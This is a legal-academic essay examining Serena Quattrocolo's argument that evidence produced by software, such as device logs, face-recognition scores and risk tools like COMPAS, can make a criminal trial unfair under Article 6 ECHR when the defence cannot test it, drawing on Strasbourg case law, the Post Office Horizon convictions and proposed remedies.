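# Serena Quattrocolo on equality of arms and automatically generated evidence under Article 6 ECHR

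## Quattrocolo's work and what she means by automatically generated evidence

Serena Quattrocolo is an Italian professor of criminal procedure who studies how evidence produced by computer programs rather than people affects criminal trials. Her central claim is that a trial risks being unfair under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights if the defence cannot check how a program reached its result, even where investigators invaded nobody's privacy. Article 6 guarantees a fair trial in the states that have joined the Convention, and the European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg Court) has the last word on what it requires. The principle at stake is equality of arms, which requires that each party be able to present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to its opponent.

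Quattrocolo is a full professor of criminal procedure at the University of Turin, according to the university's 2025 programme for *Blockchain, intelligenza artificiale e dati personali nel processo penale*. She held the same rank at the University of Eastern Piedmont from October 2016 and became dean of its law department in November 2019, according to the curriculum vitae on that university's site. In 2021 the justice minister, Marta Cartabia, appointed her to the board of experts on the reform of Italian criminal justice.

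### How the argument developed

The earliest relevant work is Quattrocolo (2018), *The impact of AI on criminal law, and its twofold procedures*, a handbook chapter she wrote with the legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo. They describe the problem of opacity, which arises when nobody can follow how a system gets from input to output because the process is secret, too technical or learned from data. Opacity makes it nearly impossible to show that automatically generated evidence is wrong. Access to the data is therefore a question not only of privacy, which Article 8 of the Convention protects, but also of equality of arms.

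Quattrocolo's lecture *Equo processo penale e sfide della società algoritmica* ("Fair criminal trial and the challenges of the algorithmic society"), printed the following year in the Italian *BioLaw Journal* (2019), states the argument at more length. In it she separates three subjects that other writers often treat as one: software that spies on suspects, evidence that algorithms produce, and software that helps a judge decide. A companion article from 2019 uses the English phrase "automated evidence" in its Italian title and reviews the Strasbourg case law. Another, her *An introduction to AI and criminal justice in Europe* (2019), is mostly about judges' decisions, and in it she says she is leaving any answers for a longer study.

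The second part of Quattrocolo (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Computational Modelling and Criminal Proceedings*, is devoted to evidence and includes a chapter called "Equality of Arms and Automatedly Generated Evidence". The third part covers "predictive justice". In the same year, she published a paper with three computer scientists, Quattrocolo, Anglano and colleagues (2020), *Technical Solutions for Legal Challenges*. They again move from privacy to equality of arms, and they add that the main legal problems AI creates need mainly technical solutions, a claim few lawyers would make so bluntly.

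Quattrocolo first proposed automatically generated evidence as a separate category in 2022, in *Il diritto delle prove penali alla luce della 'quarta rivoluzione'* ("The law of criminal evidence in the light of the 'fourth revolution'"), a chapter of a collective volume on Europe's approach to AI. She argues that courts must establish what such material can prove before admitting it at trial, and that they otherwise infringe equality of arms and the right to bring evidence in rebuttal.

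In a second text from the same year, *Giustizia penale e Intelligenza Artificiale* (2022), Quattrocolo insists that the problem is a traditional one, since lawyers have always had to ask what a given item of evidence can show. This fits well enough with her treatment of automatically generated evidence as a distinct category, because the material is new and deserves a name even if courts should ask an old question about it. She has since extended the category to generative AI, with a talk on automatically generated evidence, digital opacity and deepfakes at a 2025 conference whose programme the Università di Firenze published.

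### The definition

Automatically generated evidence is information that a computational tool generated or collected without human intervention and that is offered as proof. In the *BioLaw* article, Quattrocolo describes it as data "generated and/or collected" exclusively through a computational tool; elsewhere she uses "automated evidence" or "automatedly generated evidence" to mean the same thing. In the 2022 chapter, she adds that the information must be relevant to something a criminal trial has to establish, and cites Article 187 of the Italian code of criminal procedure, which lists the facts that evidence may be used to prove.

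Her own example is a "smart" refrigerator. Its motor starts whenever the room warms up, which happens when people are inside. If somebody commits a murder in that kitchen, investigators can use the refrigerator's software records to help work out when people were there. No person wrote these records or meant them as a statement. The software logs that the motor started at a certain minute, and a person then infers that somebody must have been in the room. A defence lawyer can challenge that inference with common sense (perhaps the oven was on), but needs to know how the software works to challenge the log itself.

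In Quattrocolo's description of such objects, "without human intervention" means that no person takes part in registering the data. The phrase cannot exclude all human involvement, or the category would be empty, since engineers designed the refrigerator and a police technician will have copied its memory.

Data that a device produces by itself are the core of the category. Data that software collects covertly are a more awkward case, because Quattrocolo deals with them twice. The software she has in mind is the trojan, a malicious program that investigators plant remotely on a suspect's phone or computer. It can copy communications, switch on the microphone or camera, track the device's location, and open or alter stored files. She first discusses the trojan as an intrusion into private life, and argues that the rules for ordinary wiretaps cannot govern something so much more invasive. But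 its output also falls within her category of evidence, because of the words "and/or collected". Even if a court found that the police were entitled to plant the program, the defendant could still argue that the recording it sent back was inaccurate or incomplete.

Quattrocolo also counts conclusions that software draws from data as automatically generated evidence. She writes of data that an algorithm has processed and of the need to verify an algorithm's output after the event, and her 2020 book covers evidence that AI instruments generate. She does not distinguish these conclusions from simple recordings. Silverman, Arnold and Gless (2024), in *Robot Testimony?*, call them "evaluative data", and their main example is the alert that a partly automated car gives when it classes its driver as drowsy. The distinction is useful because a drowsiness alert can fail in all the limited ways that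 a thermometer or clock can, and also because the rule that leads from measurements to "drowsy" is a bad one, or suits most drivers but not this one. Quattrocolo's single category is defensible, since her concern in both cases is whether the other side can check the result, but the defence will need to see much more to check a conclusion than to check a recording.

### Three test cases

Device metadata, the details a machine attaches to a file about how the file was created, clearly fit the definition, and Quattrocolo mentions them herself. When someone takes a photograph with a phone, they choose the subject and press the button, while the phone records the time and place. A single file can therefore contain both human-made evidence, the picture, and automatically generated evidence, the time stamp.

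A face-recognition match is a harder case, because the answer depends on what the program delivers. Quattrocolo asks whether the output identifies a person or merely signals points of contact between two images, which may be of uncertain origin and quality. If it only signals points of contact, and an officer then compares the faces and decides they belong to the same man, the similarity score is automatically generated evidence but the identification is the officer's. Counsel can question the officer about it. The danger is that the score and the identification have merged by the time of trial, and the court hears only that "the system identified the defendant".

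The third case is a chat message that a person wrote but that software captured and attributed to an account. A person chose the wording, as in a letter, so the message falls outside "generated". But before it reached the court, programs intercepted it, perhaps decrypted it, put it in sequence with others and tied it to a user. If the defendant denies sending it, the dispute is entirely about those operations, which fall within "collected".

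The word "exclusively" causes difficulty. Investigators usually filter and arrange intercepted messages before anyone else sees them, so on a strict reading very few chat messages would qualify, even though they are some of the evidence that most needs testing. It seems better to apply the definition to each operation between the sender's phone and the courtroom, asking which ones a program carried out on its own, than to apply it to the exhibit as a whole. Quattrocolo does not state this explicitly in the *BioLaw* article, but her reason for caring about the category supports it.

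### Why prediction is a different problem

Quattrocolo analyses automatically generated evidence separately from software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, although both put a computed result before a judge. Evidence helps a court reconstruct something that has already happened. In her English article, she writes that a criminal trial works backwards from the act to the conditions that caused it. A risk score gives the rate at which people with similar characteristics went on to offend, but does not explain why this defendant might.

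Her main illustration is *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. The sentencing court had used COMPAS, a commercial tool that combines an interview with the defendant's criminal record and compares the result with statistics for a sample population. Loomis was sentenced to six years in prison and five of extended supervision. He objected that the method was a trade secret, so nobody could see how it weighed each factor. The Supreme Court ruled against him because it considered it enough that he could use the tool's manual to compare the inputs with the final scores, but it ordered that future reports carry warnings. Quattrocolo thinks his objections mixed two complaints, one about opacity and the other about whether the criminological theory behind the tool was sound, and that the court did not notice the difference.

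In Quattrocolo's reading, a 2018 decision from the District of Columbia raises only the second complaint. A juvenile court there refused to rely on a violence-risk assessment made with SAVRY, which a professional administers without software. The weakness was in the science behind SAVRY. For that kind of weakness, Quattrocolo recommends the *Daubert* test, the US Supreme Court's criteria for admitting scientific evidence, which include whether the relevant scientific community has validated the theory.

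The boundary between automatically generated evidence and prediction is less firm than her division into chapters suggests. Loomis could not examine the weights inside COMPAS, which put him in a position very close to that of a defendant who cannot examine the program behind a face match. Quattrocolo herself lists equality of arms among the standards for judging opaque decision tools. The two problems differ because prediction also raises the question of whether a court should rest a person's liberty on group statistics at all, which full access to the program would not answer.

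### What Article 6 guarantees

Article 6(1) gives anyone facing a criminal charge the right to "a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time" before an independent and impartial tribunal. Paragraph 2 adds the presumption of innocence. Paragraph 3 lists minimum rights of the defence, two of which are relevant to evidence from software. Paragraph 3(b) guarantees "adequate time and facilities for the preparation of his defence", and facilities can include access to material held by the prosecution. Paragraph 3(d) gives the accused the right "to examine or have examined witnesses against him".

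The right to examine witnesses is hard to apply to a computer program. Counsel can question the analyst who ran the tool, but the analyst may not know how it works. Quattrocolo places the risk under paragraph 1, the general guarantee of fairness, which is broader than the list of rights in paragraph 3.

The Strasbourg Court derived equality of arms from the word "fair" in Article 6, which does not use the phrase itself. From the same word it derived the adversarial principle, which gives each party the right to know and comment on the other side's evidence and submissions. Equality of arms does not require both sides to have identical powers. The prosecution has a police force and laboratories, and Quattrocolo accepts that some imbalance is unavoidable, above all during the investigation.

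The two principles overlap, and the Court often applies them together, but one can be breached without the other. If the prosecutor sends the judges a note that the defence never sees, that breaches the adversarial principle. The accused need not show that the note did any harm, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a summary of the case law which the Court's Registry prepares and which does not bind the judges. Quattrocolo worries about a different situation, in which the prosecutor hands over a complete forensic report but only the state's laboratory has the software to check it. The defence knows the evidence and can comment on it freely, but has nothing with which to contradict it.

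Two features of the Strasbourg Court's method limit any argument under Article 6. The Court judges the fairness of the proceedings as a whole, so a later stage of the trial can repair an early defect, and several small defects can add up to a violation. It also weighs the public interest in punishing serious crime, although that interest cannot justify measures that destroy the essence of the defence's rights.

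Article 6 also contains no rules on which evidence is admissible. The Court leaves those to national law and asks whether the accused had an opportunity to challenge the authenticity of the evidence and oppose its use, and whether there was reason to doubt its reliability. It recognises that electronic evidence is easier to alter or damage than other kinds. According to the European Court of Human Rights guide, however, the Court does not apply the safeguards more strictly or more leniently for that reason.

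A Strasbourg judgment will therefore not declare automatically generated evidence inadmissible as a class. Only the national judge can exclude a doubtful item. In Italy, the judge can do so under Article 189 of the code of criminal procedure, which requires a judge who receives a kind of evidence the code does not regulate to first hear both parties on what it can prove. Quattrocolo wants judges to take that step seriously with digital tools. Otherwise, she warns, a misplaced belief that machines are infallible could revive the old system of legal proof, in which the legislator fixed in advance what each kind of evidence was worth and the judge could not disagree.

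## Why evidence the defence cannot test may breach Article 6

Quattrocolo does not number the steps of her argument, but her 2019 *BioLaw* article contains four premises:

1. A trial is fair only if the defence has a real chance to challenge the authenticity and accuracy of the evidence.
2. Nobody can show that some software output is wrong without access to how the software produced it.
3. The defence often lacks that access.
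4. A judge who hears no concrete reason for doubt tends to accept the digital result.

She concludes from these premises that relying on such evidence risks a breach of Article 6(1), with or without a breach of Article 8. Only the first premise is about law; the rest are about software, trials and judges, so a court could accept everything she says about Article 6 and still find that one of the others fails in the case before it.

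### The right to challenge evidence

Quattrocolo's leading authority for premise 1 is the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Brandstetter v. Austria* (1991). In 1983 an inspector took samples from the tanks of Karl Brandstetter, a wine merchant. A federal agricultural institute reported that the wine contained added water, and a district court convicted Brandstetter of adulterating it. He had told the district court that the inspector used a dirty bucket and bottles with water left in them, and the Austrian courts later convicted him of defamation for saying so. During the defamation appeal, the senior public prosecutor sent the judges written submissions without telling him, and the judges reproduced much of the text in their decision.

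The Supreme Court quashed that decision on an unrelated ground. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined complaints before the Court did, thought Brandstetter could have answered the prosecutor's arguments in the second round, since he had by then read them in the quashed judgment. The Court disagreed, calling this "an indirect and purely hypothetical possibility" of comment, and found a violation of Article 6(1) by six votes to three.

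Quattrocolo reads a stronger requirement into the case than the Court stated. She writes that each party must have a concrete chance to contest and falsify the other side's case, whereas the Court spoke of being able to know about and comment on the other side's evidence and observations.

Brandstetter also complained about the expert evidence, but the Court unanimously rejected that complaint. The district court had relied on an expert from the same institute that first reported him, and had refused to hear anyone else. The Court held that a fair trial does not require judges to appoint further experts just because the first one supports the prosecution. This seems to weaken Quattrocolo's argument, but Brandstetter had samples that another laboratory could test, and a defendant facing the output of a secret program usually has none. The inspector had left the samples with him, a second federal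 laboratory had found that the wine met the legal minimum, and the district court had both reports.

She cites two other judgments for general definitions, neither of them a criminal case. In *Ruiz-Mateos v. Spain* (1993), the Spanish state had expropriated a family's business group. When the family sued to recover its property, the Constitutional Court accepted observations from the state's lawyer on whether the expropriation law was valid, but did not let the family submit any. The family won in Strasbourg under Article 6(1).

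In *Kress v. France* (2001), a patient named Marlène Kress had sued a hospital and lost before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. An independent member of that court, the Government Commissioner, gives an opinion at the end of the hearing. Kress complained that she had not seen the opinion beforehand and could not reply to it. The Strasbourg Court rejected this complaint, partly because her opponent had not seen the opinion either. She won instead because the Commissioner then sat in on the judges' deliberations.

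The wording that best supports Quattrocolo's argument is in paragraph 90 of the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Bykov v. Russia* (2009). The paragraph sets out the Court's standard questions about challenging evidence, including whether the way investigators obtained it casts doubt on its "reliability or accuracy". Quattrocolo links this passage to the earlier *Schenk* and *Khan* judgments and to the later *Svetina*. The applicants in all four cases lost on Article 6.

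In *Schenk v. Switzerland* (1988), prosecutors accused Pierre Schenk of hiring a man to kill his wife. The man had secretly recorded a conversation with Schenk, and nobody disputed that the recording was unlawful. Judge Cabral Barreto recalled in a separate opinion in *Bykov* that the majority in *Schenk* found the trial fair mainly because the Swiss courts had respected the rights of the defence.

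The European Court of Human Rights' *Khan v. the United Kingdom* (2000) is a more extreme case. Police had hidden a listening device in the home of a suspected heroin dealer. Sultan Khan happened to visit, and the device recorded him admitting a part in a drug import. The prosecution accepted that it had no case without the recording. Khan agreed that the voice was his and pleaded guilty after the judge admitted the recording. The Court found a breach of Article 8, because no statute regulated such devices, but no violation of Article 6.

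An associate accused Anatoliy Bykov, a Russian industrialist, of ordering a murder. The police staged the discovery of two bodies, announced that the intended victim was dead, and sent the associate to Bykov's estate with a hidden transmitter to tell him that he had carried out the murder. They recorded sixteen minutes of conversation. The Court again found a breach of Article 8, but held by eleven votes to six that there was no breach of Article 6.

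The last of the four is the European Court of Human Rights' *Svetina v. Slovenia* (2018). Slovenian police read the messages on a dead man's phone, then examined Matjaž Svetina's phone without a court order. The Slovenian courts held that the second search was unconstitutional but refused to exclude the evidence, because the police would have identified his number anyway. The European Court found no violation. In Quattrocolo's summary, it observed that the conviction rested on other, lawfully obtained evidence.

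These defeats do not refute premise 1. The Court found the trials fair partly because the accused could challenge the evidence, which suggests that it might decide differently if they could not. But this is an inference from cases the defence lost, and it would be wrong to cite them as condemning untestable evidence. The arguments in these cases were also mostly about how the police had behaved. Khan did not dispute what the device had recorded. Bykov did call the recording unreliable, but he mainly objected to how others interpreted the conversation. At his trial, a technical expert explained how the police had recorded the radio signal, and a sound expert explained how the transcript was produced. Quattrocolo's defendant lacks comparable explanations of the evidence.

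### Output that nobody can check from outside

Quattrocolo treats premise 2 as a working assumption. Nobody, she writes, can falsify data that an algorithm has processed without access to its source code, the human-readable instructions from which a program is built. (Whether the code would be enough is a separate question.)

The premise is false when stated so broadly. The Slovenian Supreme Court pointed out in *Svetina* that the police could have found out whose phone had sent the crucial message by calling the number. Anyone who doubted the phone's records could have done the same. A smart refrigerator's log may conflict with an electricity meter's readings, or with the account of a neighbour who saw the house empty.

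The premise is much stronger where there is no independent record of the same fact. Suppose a program reports that two faces are 94 per cent similar, and there is no second measurement to compare with that score. A good alibi might persuade the court that the match is wrong, but it would not show what went wrong, and a defendant without an alibi can only say that he disagrees with the score. Quattrocolo allows for this difference a page later, where she says more carefully that the result *may* be beyond criticism if secret code or some other feature of the software prevents the other side from contesting its accuracy. Premise 2 should therefore be read as a claim about some items of evidence, and the defence has to show in each case that the item is one of them.

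### Who has access

Two of her reasons for premise 3 are practical. First, covert interception tools depend on secrecy, so the police are unlikely to use programs whose code anyone can read. Second, the prosecution has access to the best technology and, she says, effectively unlimited funds, whereas few defendants can pay for an expert to examine a program even if a court allows it.

The defence has some legal help. According to the European Court of Human Rights guide to Article 6, prosecutors must as a rule disclose all material evidence they hold, including anything that bears on the reliability or completeness of other evidence. Withholding the technical details behind an expert report may itself raise an issue of equality of arms, and Quattrocolo makes a similar argument.

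But the right to disclosure is not absolute. National courts may weigh it against the need to keep police methods secret, provided that any restriction is strictly necessary and the procedure makes up for the difficulty it causes the defence. They may also expect the accused to give specific reasons for wanting a document. This is hard to do for someone who suspects a fault in a program, because he needs the material he is requesting to find the fault.

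Quattrocolo argues that algorithmic evidence produces the "most extreme" form of the knowledge imbalance (the gap between the parties in access to expertise and technology), because the result may be impossible to criticise at all. This is her reply to the objection that defendants have always struggled to answer specialists and courts have managed. She accepts that the imbalance has existed since courts first used technical experts, and gives the arrival of DNA profiling and the use of brain scans to assess criminal responsibility as earlier examples.

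That reply is consistent with Quattrocolo's view in 2022 that the problem is a traditional one, if the traditional question is what an item of evidence can prove. The answer depends on personal factors for a witness and on how the particular program works for software. Her claim that things have become worse concerns whether the opponent can find out how the program works. Even on that point, "most extreme" is too strong for the category as a whole. A defence expert who can retest a DNA sample is better off than one who cannot inspect a program, but a defendant whose sample the laboratory has used up is not obviously better off than one whose expert cannot inspect the program.

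A harder objection arises when the company that sells a tool keeps its code from the police and the prosecutor too. Neither side can then examine the code, so neither seems to be at a disadvantage. Quattrocolo cites *Kress* in support, but the case is an obstacle to her argument here because the Court held that the applicant could not use equality of arms to demand submissions that her opponent had not seen either.

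One answer is that equal ignorance harms the accused more than the prosecutor. The prosecutor already has a result that supports the charge and is content to leave it untested, while the accused needs to undermine it. This argument has some force, but it depends on how much each party stands to lose, whereas the Court in *Kress* compared what the parties had seen.

The right to challenge evidence can support the argument without equality of arms, and relying on it alone is simpler because it requires no comparison between the defence and the prosecution. The questions in paragraph 90 of *Bykov* concern only the accused, and an accused who cannot challenge the authenticity of the evidence has the same complaint whether or not the prosecutor knows any more than he does. The adversarial principle helps less, because it covers material put before the court, and nobody has put the code before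 it. In *Brandstetter* the Court called equality of arms "only one feature" of a fair trial. Quattrocolo blurs the distinction between equality of arms and the right to challenge evidence by treating the right to contest accuracy as part of equality of arms.

However, the duty of disclosure covers only what the prosecution possesses, so it does not extend to code that the prosecutor has never had. Unless the national court can get the code from the company, it can protect the accused only by excluding the software's result or giving it little weight.

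### Whether judges believe the machine

Premise 4 is a prediction about how judges will behave. Quattrocolo argues that a judge may have no reason to doubt a digital result if the defence cannot point to a concrete flaw, and may come to believe that digital data are free of error. She thinks the danger is greatest in systems where the parties, rather than the judge, are responsible for producing evidence. *Brandstetter*, a case from a country where judges appoint experts themselves, slightly supports this prediction. The district court ordered a third analysis of the wine after the defence produced a laboratory report that contradicted the first.

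England provides a much larger test, because its law makes the judge's supposed habit a rule. From 1984, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this requirement burdensome, and Parliament repealed it in 1999 on the Commission's recommendation. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. If the defence produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. But a defendant with no access to the system may struggle to find that evidence.

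The Post Office cases show what can happen when the defence cannot test automatically generated evidence. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office held the people who ran the branches responsible and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon. In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in the system could produce false shortfalls, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions together. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

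The Court of Appeal put much of the blame on the Post Office, which had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose known problems to the people it prosecuted, so the convictions cannot all be blamed on the presumption. Many defendants pleaded guilty, so no court tested the figures in their cases. The Post Office could also find out more than the defendants could, because it could ask Fujitsu's engineers, who knew about the bugs. The affair does show how premises 3 and 4 reinforce each other. The branch managers could see a shortfall on the screen but not what had caused it, and without a known cause the courts took the figure to be true.

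One trial suggests that premise 4 may be too mild. In 2010, Seema Misra's lawyers raised doubts about Horizon and called a computer expert to explain them. The jury still convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison. Her expert could describe faults the system might have, but lacked the records needed to show that one of them had caused her losses.

The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on the presumption from January to April 2025, and the presumption was still in force when the call closed. The ministry distinguished software-generated evidence from everyday digital material, such as text messages, photographs and reports of what police extracted from a phone, and proposed to leave the everyday material out of any reform. That would exclude much of what Quattrocolo means by data "collected" by a computational tool.

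### Why respect for privacy is not enough

Quattrocolo treats *Khan* and *Schenk* as the link between the general rules on evidence and the rules on covert surveillance. The Court had already held that Khan's trial was fair although the police had breached Article 8. Quattrocolo argues that the converse is also possible. If fairness depends on whether the accused could challenge the evidence, a trial can be unfair even when the police had a valid warrant and followed every privacy rule, because their compliance does not give him that chance. Quattrocolo and colleagues therefore urge lawyers to shift their attention from privacy to whether the accused can challenge the evidence.

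A minority of Strasbourg judges took views that would have made the shift less necessary, but none of those views prevailed. The four dissenters in *Schenk* thought that no trial could be fair if the court admitted evidence obtained in breach of a Convention right. Judge Loucaides largely agreed in *Khan*, warning that the police would otherwise have little reason to stop obtaining evidence this way. In *Bykov*, Judge Cabral Barreto proposed, as a compromise, that a breach of Article 8 should create a presumption that the trial was unfair. A defendant who proves only that the police violated his privacy may therefore win a judgment in Strasbourg even though the Court finds that his trial was fair. This gives defence lawyers a practical reason to follow Quattrocolo's advice.

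However, the Court judges the trial as a whole, so one item of evidence that the defence cannot test need not make it unfair. The recording in Bykov's case played a limited part in his conviction. The key evidence was his associate's original statement to the security service, made before the police operation began, and Bykov had been able to question the man during the investigation. Quattrocolo allows for this when she writes of an implicit "risk" to equality of arms and says that the inability to verify an algorithm's output afterwards *may* contain the seed of a violation. On this reading, the concern is much more serious when the whole case depends on a face match than when a time stamp merely confirms what three witnesses said.

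*Khan* complicates even that modest version, because the tape was the whole case against him and he still lost. The Court explained in *Bykov* that evidence needs less support from other material when it is very strong and "there is no risk of its being unreliable". That is reasonable for a recording of a voice the speaker admits is his own. But when nobody outside the company has examined the software, a court may see no risk simply because nobody was in a position to find one. The defence's best answer is the Court's statement in the same judgment that fair procedures for examining evidence matter even more when its reliability is disputed. To rely on that, the accused must first dispute the evidence's reliability, and Misra's trial shows how little that can achieve without the records to support it.

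## What the defence would need to see in order to test the evidence

A defendant who doubts a program's output, as Seema Misra did, has to know what to ask for. In her *BioLaw* article, Quattrocolo concludes that the source code would often not be enough, although it is the obvious request and her argument starts from it.

### What source code can show

Quattrocolo says a party can achieve transparency by getting access to a program's source code, inputs and outputs. She sees two reasons why such access may not help, besides the secrecy of covert tools and the need for an expert to read the code. First, even when anyone can read the code, it may be impossible to check a particular result afterwards if the developers did not design the program to allow it. Second, when a program learns from data, even its developers may be unable to validate its output.

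Her point about design relies on a distinction she takes from "Accountable Algorithms", a 2017 article by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues. Transparency concerns what outsiders can inspect, whereas accountability is a system's capacity to show how given inputs led to given results. Suppose the police copy a phone's data using a program that has public code but keeps no record of the settings they chose or the files it skipped. The program is transparent, but nobody can reconstruct what it did to this phone. A program with secret code that logged every step would be more useful to the defence.

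Accountability also has limits. Kroll and colleagues want systems that can prove they applied the same announced rules in every case. In *When it is (also) algorithms and AI that decide on criminal matters*, Lasagni and Contissa (2020) report critics' objection that such proof does not explain why the program reached a particular result about a particular person. A program can also apply a bad rule consistently, so the defence also needs validation, which tests whether the results are accurate.

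Lasagni and Contissa also explain why source code is less informative when a system uses machine learning. The programmer writes a procedure that extracts rules from examples, rather than writing the rules directly as in an ordinary program, and the result is a trained model. The source code shows the learning procedure but not the final configuration of the model, which produces the face match.

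Even when a system follows fixed rules, the defence may be unable to test its output without the data it used. Lasagni and Contissa give the example of Admission Post-Bac, France's former university enrolment system. In 2016 the French commission on access to administrative documents supported releasing its code. Experts who studied the code still could not reconstruct the system's full logic, because it also used outside databases they had not seen. A chapter in Lasagni, Contissa and Caianiello (2025), *Facilitating Judicial Cooperation in the EU*, therefore calls for access to the datasets and processing methods as well as the code.

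Quattrocolo's point about learning systems goes too far if it means that nobody can check their results. It may be impossible to say why a model scored two faces as 94 per cent similar, but anyone with access to the same version can run it on a thousand pairs of photographs of similar quality to those in the case, where the identities are known, and count its mistakes. The result would give the court a reason to trust or distrust the score. This test requires the police or the company to have kept the version they used, since an updated model may give a different answer.

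Sometimes the code does reveal faults that would otherwise stay hidden. Palmiotto (2020), in *Regulating Algorithmic Opacity in Criminal Proceedings*, describes how defendants in Minnesota sought the source code of the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, a breath-alcohol meter. Analysis of the code showed that power surges and mobile phones could cause false readings. The device also converted breath alcohol to blood alcohol at a fixed ratio of 2100 to 1. The ratio varies between people, so the device could overestimate the blood alcohol of anyone whose ratio was lower.

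The American law professor Andrea Roth describes a less successful challenge in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024). An expert who reviewed the code of another breath meter, the Alcotest 7110, documented 19,500 errors and believed that nine of them could affect a reading. The court refused to exclude the disputed reading, partly because the expert could not say with reasonable certainty that an error had made it wrong. Misra's defence had also failed because it could not link an error to the disputed evidence, but in this case the expert had the code.

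### The refrigerator log in numbers

Quattrocolo's example of a smart refrigerator can illustrate what else the defence might need. Suppose that the murder victim lived alone, the prosecution says a visitor came on Tuesday evening, and the log shows an extra cooling cycle at 9.40 p.m. Suppose also, using invented figures, that an extra cycle occurs on 90 per cent of evenings with a visitor and 30 per cent of evenings without one. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3, so the log triples the odds that a visitor was there.

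The chance that there was a visitor also depends on the other evidence. If that evidence put the chance at 20 per cent, the odds were 1 to 4. The log raises them to 3 to 4, a chance of about 43 per cent, so it is still more likely that nobody came. A judge who hears only that the refrigerator reacts to nine visitors out of ten could easily take this to mean a 90 per cent chance of a visitor.

| Extra cycle with a visitor | Extra cycle without a visitor | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a visitor, if 20% before |
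|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |

The defence should concentrate on the 30 per cent, the estimated share of the victim's solitary evenings on which the motor ran an extra cycle. If the victim often cooked late and the true figure was 60 per cent, the log would be half as strong as evidence that somebody else was there. The prosecution may never have worked this figure out, because it is natural to think only about what the refrigerator does when there is a visitor.

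An expert could learn from the code what temperature starts the motor, whether the software records a routine defrost as a cooling cycle, and how it sets its clock. The clock matters a great deal if the case depends on 9.40 p.m. But the code would not show how often this kitchen warms up while the victim is alone, because that depends on the oven, the weather and the victim's habits. The manufacturer's error rate would not show this either. It might show how often the software misses a cycle or records one that never happened, but the defence's point is that a genuine cycle can have an innocent cause.

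The best source is the same refrigerator's log for other evenings. If other records show that the victim was alone on twenty of them, and the log has an extra cycle on six of those, that gives the 30 per cent. Twenty evenings is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 52 per cent, and the likelihood ratio anywhere from roughly 1.7 to 6. For the 90 per cent, a test would help more. An expert could put a refrigerator of the same model, running the same software, in the kitchen, bring in a second person and see how often the motor responds. If investigators copied only Tuesday's entries, they left out the most useful evidence for the defence.

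The refrigerator is an easy case because anyone can count evenings. Roth discusses a much harder one, software that interprets mixed DNA samples and reports a likelihood ratio. Studies can show how often the software includes someone who did not contribute to the mixture, but not whether a reported ratio is ten times too high, because no true ratio exists to compare it with. Roth recommends that independent experts examine the code and the assumptions behind it, alongside stress tests and more complex studies. This suggests, as a rough rule, that the defence has a stronger argument for seeing the code when a number is harder to check against known cases.

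### Quattrocolo's remedies

As a first, technical remedy, Quattrocolo and colleagues propose methods for assessing whether evidence from mobile devices, including conversations, is complete and correct. A conversation is incomplete if the forensic program failed to recover a reply, even when every recovered message is genuine, and incorrect if the program altered a message, its time or its sender. As an example of how evidence can be incorrect, Palmiotto cites researchers who found that someone could change all the timestamps that EnCase, a widely used forensic program, collects from a computer, and leave no trace. Both checks require something to compare the exhibit with, ideally the raw data, which defendants in the encrypted-phone cases have also demanded.

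The second remedy is the *Daubert* test, which assesses the scientific theory behind a tool. As Lasagni and Contissa summarise it, a court asks whether the theory has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, and what standards govern its use. Quattrocolo writes that most of the higher courts that keep case law uniform, including European ones, have adopted these criteria as a reference. The criteria would have been useful for challenging the fixed ratio in the Minnesota breath meter, because the ratio was a scientific assumption, not a programming mistake. They would be of little use for testing the refrigerator evidence. The theory that people warm a room is sound, but the court would still not know how often this kitchen warms up without a visitor.

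*Daubert* also has a gap in the US itself. According to Roth, courts there apply it only to human experts. If the prosecution introduces a machine's output without an expert to present it, the defence has nobody to cross-examine, and the output has to meet only the less demanding general requirements of relevance and authenticity.

Quattrocolo's third remedy, the hearing under Article 189 of the Italian code of criminal procedure, avoids that gap because it depends on the kind of evidence, not on who presents it. She explains that the judge does for each new digital tool what the legislator has already done for the kinds of evidence the code regulates. In the refrigerator case, the prosecution would have to say whether it offers the log to prove that the motor ran, that the room warmed up or that a visitor came. The defence could then accept the log as proof that the motor ran but dispute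 it as proof that a visitor came.

This is the most promising of the three for an Italian defendant, because it makes the parties argue openly about the evidence before the judge has grown used to it. But it lets them speak without giving them any information. Defence counsel who has never seen the entries for the other evenings can say only that the log might have an innocent explanation, and Quattrocolo expects judges to dismiss that sort of vague doubt.

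In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court was satisfied with much less. It thought it enough that the defendant could compare the inputs and the score with the COMPAS manual. That comparison would reveal that a clerk had entered the wrong number of previous convictions, but not that the program gave convictions too much weight. Lasagni and Contissa note that nobody had validated COMPAS for the population of Wisconsin either. Figures measured elsewhere might therefore not have applied there. The court required later reports to warn judges of the trade secret and of the doubts about the tool's reliability, but these warnings do not help a defendant to resolve those doubts.

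### Proposals from other scholars

Palmiotto agrees with Quattrocolo that transparency is insufficient but relies on a different part of Article 6, paragraph 3(d). She treats algorithmic evidence as a kind of witness, so that the paragraph applies whenever the evidence could form a material basis for a conviction. She therefore asks for procedural rules on how the defence obtains information about a program and gets an expert to interpret it. In her view, better explanations from engineers would help but would not give the accused any rights.

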